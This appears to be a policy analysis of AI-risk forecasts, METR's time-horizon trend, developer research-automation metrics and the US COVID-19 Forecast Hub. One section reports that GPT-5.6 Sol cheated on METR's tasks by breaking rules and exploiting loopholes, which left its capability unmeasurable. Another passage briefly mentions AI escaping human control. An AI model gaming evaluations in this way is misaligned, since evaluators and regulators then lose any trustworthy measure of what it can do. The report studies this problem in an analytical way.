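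LEAP's experts answered a similar question, and they also considered worlds with slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO at launch | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

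AIRO's forecast of 6% by 2050 is higher than the experts' forecast for rapid progress. If the AI models gave the same risk as the experts for each scenario and differed only on how likely each scenario was, their overall forecast would be between 1% and 5%. The models therefore seem to assign a higher risk to AI at a given speed of progress, unless the difference comes from the wording of the questions.

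At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The other two forecasts must therefore average 6%, which puts each of them between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5. The median would be between 6% and 7.5% with only OpenAI's models, and between 3% and 4.5% with only Anthropic's. The choice of companies clearly affects the headline number, but two models per company are too few to show that either company's models tend to forecast high or low.

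The two companies also supply all the forecasts of a risk that their own products may cause. A median of four protects against one strange forecast but not against two. If both Anthropic models had put the risk at zero, the dashboard would have shown between 2.25% and 3.75% instead of 6%. Neither company is known to have trained its models to give particular estimates of AI risk. But training a model to avoid sounding alarmist, for instance, could unintentionally shift its estimates, and an outsider would struggle to detect this. Opus 5's low forecast suggests that a model need not repeat its maker's opinions. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

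The institute could reduce this dependence by reserving places for models from other developers, even if they scored lower on the ECI. Adding one model from each of two more companies would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with four of the six models, still a majority but one that neither company would hold alone. The institute already publishes the forecasts separately, which lets readers see when the median depends on one company.

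AIRO also covers smaller harms, including epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their users' intentions. An incident can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage, and the dashboard treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equivalent. A cyberattack could therefore count as a disaster on that scale without killing anyone, so a health ministry would be wrong to read the forecast as a number of deaths.

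Some of the forecasts depend on how capable AI becomes. The median of the models' forecasts for the top ECI score in March 2027 was 176. Assuming a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast raised the forecast chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. A government could use such a forecast to decide in advance what to do if AI improves faster than expected.

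Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea. Experts at the institute thought the models had improved but were still worse than the best human forecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. If high ECI scores were more likely in a world where governments had given up on regulation, the missing regulation would cause part of the extra risk, and slowing AI progress would reduce the risk by less than the factor of 1.42 suggests.

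By October 2026 the forecast for 2050 had fallen from 6% to under 5%, according to Harford. News may have lowered the models' estimates, or newer models may have replaced some of the original four. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. To distinguish these causes, the institute could run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks whenever it changed the group. Without such a check, a regulator could not tell from a lower forecast whether the world had become safer.

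### From next month's questions to 2050

The institute's first argument for trusting AIRO is accuracy. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between AI and the best human forecasters was closing on the institute's own benchmark. The institute calls this "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. It adds that models don't tire, can answer far more questions than people can, and can update their answers as events unfold.

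Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas AI companies have kept submitting better systems. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions cover data-rich subjects, such as weather and finance, where AI does well. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the date of the human scores.

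Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a problem that matters more for AIRO. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a good forecast. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found none that reliably did better. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no skill of their own would be expected to pass a 5% test by luck. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. A model can therefore do well on such questions by staying close to the market price, but there is no comparable price to follow for a catastrophe in 2050.

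Even undisputed skill on short-term questions would leave most of AIRO's estimate untested. Only 0.47 percentage points of the 6% chance by 2050 fall before the end of 2030, so more than nine tenths of the risk lies in the following two decades. Reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would only slightly favour the experts' 2% estimate over the models' 6%, because the experts gave that outcome a 98% chance and the models gave it 94%.

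Harford, an economist who writes about forecasting, sees more promise in the smaller harms. Losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives are easier to observe and might provide evidence about larger risks. If AIRO accurately forecast the frequency of billion-pound cyber incidents for five years, its forecasts of hundred-billion-pound incidents would deserve more trust, provided both arise in much the same way. The inference is much weaker for a catastrophe that requires an AI system to escape human control, because even a decade of ordinary cybercrime might provide no evidence about that step.

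A more basic objection comes from one of LEAP's own advisers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who considers the panel extremely valuable. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which he co-wrote, argues that probabilities have no authority of their own, and that people trust them because most come from a tested method, which estimates of human extinction lack. An official who restricts people's freedom must be able to justify it to the public, and citing a forecast of 10% does not do that if the forecasters cannot explain the number.

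AIRO's main forecasts concern the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction, but they have the same weakness, since AI has never caused such an event. The objection is less damaging to the cybercrime forecasts, which can draw on years of FBI records. A government that ignores every estimate of catastrophic risk still has to decide how much to spend on prevention. Presumably, on the essay's view, that decision should rest on reasons the public can examine. LEAP collects written reasons with its forecasts, and these reasons might be more useful to an official than the median forecast.

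### A panel with much higher estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported far more alarming figures from a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts came from 37 countries and from industry, government, academia and civil society, a wider range of institutions than LEAP drew on. They took part anonymously as individuals, and their employers did not have to endorse the results. Two worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the results.

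For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic", if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

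Most of the gap between these figures and AIRO's 0.47% comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Here it can mean more than a million deaths, whereas AIRO's threshold is more than 800 times as high. It can also mean more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

LEAP's ninth survey allows a closer comparison because it asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance at 62% by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031, but if they were assuming that the event happens at all, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is similar, although it covers only one of the 24 risks and requires a million deaths or the same financial loss. But the Delphi definition also includes slow and intangible harms, which a single event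 would not capture.

The way the researchers asked the question may also have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea how bad a risk was might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. A few very high answers may also have pulled up the averages. The institute usually reports medians, which such answers affect less. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

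That line could determine whether a regulator has to act. IDM reports that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would normally require action. Under this rule, a regulator using the Delphi results would have to act on 18 risks at once, while one using AIRO's main forecast would not have to act on AI at all. The regulator would need to settle the definition of catastrophe before choosing a panel. Otherwise, it could pick whichever panel supported the decision it already preferred.

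### What officials wanted in a simulated crisis

No developer or government appears to have said publicly that LEAP, AIRO, the biological study or the Delphi survey changed any of its decisions. The institute designed LEAP with officials in mind and invited the kinds of experts they would likely consult, but it is unclear whether officials read the results or what they do with them.

Exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France give some idea of what such officials would find useful. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials in each country played Cabinet members during a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer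 had received public money. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards, so the government could no longer control the problem through one company.

The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves. They depended on what its developer chose to tell them, which they knew might be biased. They also lacked an agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what kind of situation they were in instead of responding to it. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed power grids, hospitals and other essential services were, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

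Afterwards, the officials' priorities included thresholds agreed in advance, independent experts who could test AI models, and regular reviews of national cyberdefences. They also wanted developers to routinely send information to governments, and suggested using public funding and purchasing as leverage. Shamir and colleagues do not list long-range probabilities of catastrophe among the priorities. This is weak evidence against such forecasts, because a Cabinet in the middle of a cyberattack has little use for an estimate about 2050, and officials planning a ten-year budget might answer differently.

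Conditional forecasts come closest to what the officials asked for. The biological study links a test result to a level of risk, and that risk to specific safeguards, so a government could agree beforehand to require DNA screening once a model matched the top virologists. A model would have met that condition in April 2025, about five years before most experts expected. A government that had planned around those forecasts would not have had the screening law ready.

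## METR's time horizon and the developers' own measures

Many forecasts of AI risk depend on how fast AI is improving, and many forecasters judge that speed by one chart from METR. It plots the length of tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line, which people extend to future dates.

Several parties now use METR's chart as a shared tool, though no developer, evaluator or regulator designed it as one. Developers give METR access to their models, METR measures them, and others extrapolate from the results. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR examine their most capable internal models for a separate study of AI agents, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR runs its tests on Inspect, open-source software that AISI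 developed, and AISI tracks a similar trend for cyber tasks. The AI Futures Project, which produced the Automated Coder forecast, uses METR's definition of task length. The *International AI Safety Report* also relies on the chart, as Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

### From human hours to a doubling time

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

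METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

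P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5's were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The curve relating success rate to task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the same model would have a 20% chance at tasks of about 52 hours. The 80% horizon matters more to a company that needs dependable work, while the long tasks matter more to a regulator worried about attackers, who can tolerate failed attempts. Repeated attempts only help on some tasks, though. On tasks of 90 minutes to three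 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so repetition could only help with the rest.

### Extending the line by a year

In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% horizon: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. People also often quote a doubling time of four months. The table extrapolates from METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, measured on a revised set of tasks.

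| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | After two years | Time until 160 hours (four working weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours | 14 months |
| Four months | 43 hours | 341 hours | 20 months |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours | 21 months |

The highest result is 2.5 times the lowest after one year and six times the lowest after two. A government that wanted a safeguard in place before models could do a month's work would have 14 months if its analysts started the trend in 2024, or 21 months if they started it in 2023.

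For about the first 19 months of a forecast, uncertainty about the starting point matters more than the choice between doubling times of 89 and 131 days. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time it calculated from 2024 onward fell from 109 days to 89. AISI's cyber trend depends just as much on the period measured. Task length grows 2.8-fold a year at the earlier rate and more than fivefold at the more recent one.

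By the end of 2027, models in the AI Futures Project's original scenario, *AI 2027*, complete tasks that take humans more than a year. Starting from Opus 4.5, METR's 50% horizon would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours by then only if it doubled every 89 days.

In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she called her forecast much too conservative. By November, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026). That is close to her 80th percentile, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed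 its tasks again in the meantime.

### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheated

METR can only measure a model if its tests include tasks that the model fails. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them and estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on its ability. The interval around its 12-hour estimate stretched from about 5 hours to 66. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

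Longer tests are expensive. To get two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, and more if some attempts failed.

In June METR had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, and METR normally counts it as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting it as failure gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave over 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed the data for several long tasks. R&D World quotes METR's conclusion that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

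The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule alone can shift the estimate by a year and a half of progress. METR's usual rule makes sense for an employer, who gains nothing from a faked result, but less so for a safety forecast, because a model that gets around the rules of a test may be more dangerous than its low score suggests. No developer or regulator has agreed with METR on which rule to use for which purpose. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

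*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's tests. Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

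Critics have also attacked the human timings. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took them from a small, biased sample of its peers. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that errors in the timings could greatly change any one model's horizon but would affect the trend much less. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

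### Tests and real work

A time horizon of a working week doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR writes that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and that its timings resemble those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for reliability and that the tasks cover only software.

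OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real internal research tasks on their own in March and October. Fitting a curve like METR's to those rates, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, gives rough time horizons for OpenAI's own work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
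| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Each fit rests on two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, so these estimates could easily be wrong by a wide margin. Even so, the same results can suggest fast progress or almost none, depending on which horizon is used.

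In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He compares these figures with the horizons that other forecasters infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the index doubles the 80% horizon. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

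A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If the gap stayed constant, forecasters could add 20 months to their dates. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed correction would work. Five months of data from one company, at one success rate, are weak evidence for that. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. If researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, the success rate would understate the progress.

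Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over these kinds of work, so it would change if the mix changed.

### Figures that only the developer can produce

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so a sceptic like ErnestScribbler can recompute the time horizon trend. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that for the company's index of AI-led research. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An outsider could check the rise by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings, but would need the company's internal records. Without such a check, outsiders can't tell whether Claude did more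 of the research or the rating models started to classify more of the same kind of work as AI-led.

Two published values are also a weak basis for a forecast. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be 51% in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds multiply by the same factor every six months, it will be about 92%. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

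OpenAI claimed in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined and measured itself. Its success rates by task length are more useful to outsiders because they allow calculations like Naam's, but only OpenAI knows which tasks it counted and how it judged success. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

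METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company, with access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, computing data, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

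METR's headline number depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card released with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Including them therefore changed the estimate on this index by much less than the remaining uncertainty.

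The private data may have mattered more for METR's judgment of what caused the speed-up. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish answered that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who offer a rival explanation: faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Because of the redactions, readers can't compare the evidence for the two accounts.

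Access did let METR discount some weak evidence. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which had a small sample and coarse questions, provided little evidence about the level of risk. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a newer arrangement that gives six METR staff "employee-like" access. Like all of METR's work of this kind, it depends on the company's cooperation.

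### Proposals for common reporting

OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Its report suggests what such a requirement could cover, including success rates by task length and kind of work, spending on agents, and the share of ideas that come from people. A requirement that let each company choose its own definitions would repeat the problem with the EU's risk tiers. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% already look comparable but aren't, because Anthropic's figure is a share of research work and OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks of a certain length.

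Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a single number that every developer could report (Zvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures as a first step and hopes companies will use the measure in shared safety standards.

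Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't require harder tasks as models improve. But it captures only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and companies that split text into different units or test on different text will get different scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities on OpenAI's graph, while METR's 50% horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours between the two models. A safety standard based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that change.

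METR has tried a measure that outsiders could reproduce more easily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real progress. No company can redact these results, but the human cost is very uncertain, and one contest may not represent research inside a large developer.

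### Decisions tied to the trends

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, comes closest to tying a decision to one of these measures. It has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

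Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, just below the threshold of two. Its public statement was consistent with that estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold. Boutilier found the incentive to shade a report strongest in borderline cases like this one. After reading METR's November report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a change to any release or training run because of the threshold.

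The time horizon has informed safety judgments, though mostly METR's own. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a low-risk improvement and cited a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR's template for safety frameworks uses a time horizon as its cyber threshold, but the template is not binding. A company that adopted it would need a rule for scoring cheating. If the limit were 16 hours, for example, Sol would have been under it on METR's usual scoring and far over it on the most generous scoring.

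No public authority appears to have tied a duty or penalty to a time horizon or to a developer's measure of research automation. Zvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence missing from METR's public report.

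## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst began collecting forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic in a public archive, the Forecast Hub. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The forecasters included individuals and teams from universities, consultancies, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US Army's engineers, Walmart, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Together they produced a joint forecast every week, and a few weeks later anyone could see how accurate it had been.

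The Hub built on influenza forecasting contests that the CDC had run since 2013. The CDC's Matthew Biggerstaff calls those contests the backbone of the COVID-19 work (Biggerstaff, in *Connecting Forecasting Research to Decision-making Needs*).

### One week of forecasting

The Hub fixed the questions in advance. Teams forecast the deaths that each state would report in each coming week, from Sunday to Saturday, and could also forecast cases and hospital admissions. The Hub named the source that would settle each question. For deaths, this was the count that Johns Hopkins University compiled from state and local health departments. For a team submitting on Monday 12 October 2020, "one week ahead" meant the deaths reported in the week ending Saturday 17 October. These definitions prevented later arguments about which event a team had meant, which can arise when AI developers define their own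 risk tiers.

Each team uploaded a table in a standard format, in which most rows were quantiles. If a team's 0.975 quantile for a state was 130 deaths, the team estimated a 97.5% chance of 130 deaths or fewer. For deaths, teams could give 23 quantiles: a median and the endpoints of 11 intervals around it. For cases, they gave at most seven, because the Hub also accepted case forecasts for more than 3,000 counties.

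The teams sent their files to GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, where software checked the dates and format. The Hub never rejected a forecast because the numbers looked implausible or the forecaster lacked credentials. Every file had a time stamp, so no team could improve its forecast after seeing the outcome. Teams that found a bug could send a corrected file if they confirmed they had used no newer data, and both versions stayed visible.

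After the Monday deadline, the laboratory combined the eligible forecasts into an ensemble, and the CDC updated its public forecasting page. The Hub was designed to be easy to join. In the first month, its staff downloaded forecasts from teams' websites and converted them to the right format.

### Combining the forecasts

At first the ensemble was the mean of all the forecasts at each quantile. In late July 2020 the Hub switched to the median, which a single faulty model has little effect on. It calculated the median separately for every quantile, place and week.

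In a typical week, the hub received forecasts of weekly deaths from 37 models. One team could therefore move the median only as far as the next team's forecast, which was usually close. A developer has far more influence on a median of only three forecasts, its own and those of one evaluator and one regulator.

The Hub also tried a weighted median of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. It did no better than the simple median at forecasting cases. CDC's *Behind the Model* confirms that the agency still uses the simple median.

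### The weighted interval score

The Hub's evaluations use the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain in detail. Lower scores are better. With the usual weights, it can be written as

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2 × widthₖ + missₖ)] / (K + ½)

where y is the outcome, m is the forecast median and K is the number of intervals. For each interval, α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it (0.05 for a 95% interval), and the miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the outcome falls inside. Forecasters therefore pay a little for wide intervals and a lot for missing.

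The table compares two invented forecasts of weekly deaths, each with only two intervals.

| | Cautious team | Confident team |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% interval | 900 to 1,100 | 970 to 1,030 |
| 95% interval | 700 to 1,300 | 900 to 1,100 |
| Score if 1,050 people die | 36 | 26 |
| Score if 1,400 people die | 266 | 356 |

If 1,400 people die, the cautious team's score starts with half its error, which is 200. Its 50% interval adds 50 for its width and 300 for missing the outcome, and its 95% interval adds 15 and 100 for the same reasons. The total is 665, which is divided by 2.5 to give a score of 266. A team that forecast exactly 1,000 deaths, with no interval, would score 400, the same as its error. The score is proper, which means a team gets its best expected score by reporting the ranges it actually believes.

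The choice of score matters most when every forecast is badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, with averages of 60 and 80, of a quantity that turns out to be 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, slightly favours the first forecast because it is more spread out. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the second by 88.9 to 105.3 because its numbers were closer to the outcome (figures from the 2022 *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues). A hospital that had prepared for the second forecast's bad case would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 under the first. But Bracher and colleagues say the logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single misguided forecast is very harmful. Most forecasts of AI catastrophes would be very harmful if they were misguided.

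### How accurate the forecasts were

Researchers from the Hub, the CDC and the forecasting teams scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The models included the ensemble and a deliberately simple baseline, which used the latest weekly count as its median for every future week and based its range on past changes. The ensemble had the best overall score, and its error was 39% lower than the baseline's. Nine of the other 27 models did no better than the baseline.

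The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 85% of the time. It was also the only model whose 50% and 95% intervals contained close to 50% and 95% of outcomes, respectively. An official choosing one forecast in advance would value that consistency, because nobody could predict which individual model would do best the next week.

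These averages obscure poorer performance in the weeks when officials most needed a warning. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some state waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. Forecasts four weeks ahead also had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and forecasts 20 weeks ahead had three to four times as much.

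Case forecasts were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of them. Of these, 97% were for counties and 280,132 were for states and territories, although the abstract calls them "state-level" forecasts. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level.

Most of the teams were overconfident. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, even the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week missed the outcome in more than half of the 50 states, while well-calibrated intervals would miss in two or three on average. The baseline beat most teams during rapid changes because its intervals were wider,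 even though it never predicted a change.

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by some weeks, so a rise in cases warned forecasters that deaths would rise. No comparable public signal reliably preceded a rise in cases. Combining models could not correct the resulting errors in case forecasts, since most models erred in the same direction.

One model beat the ensemble on most measures of case forecasting. Its makers combined three machine learning models and adjusted the weights by hand each week. They stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so a health department relying on the model would have lost it just before the Delta wave. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes another model that, according to its designers, consistently outperformed the ensemble with the help of data on virus variants.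 Their comparison suggests that better data could have helped more than better averaging.

CDC staff and members of the competing teams co-wrote these evaluations, so they were partly judging their own work. They published unflattering results anyway, and anyone can recalculate the scores from the public archive.

### Why the CDC dropped case forecasts
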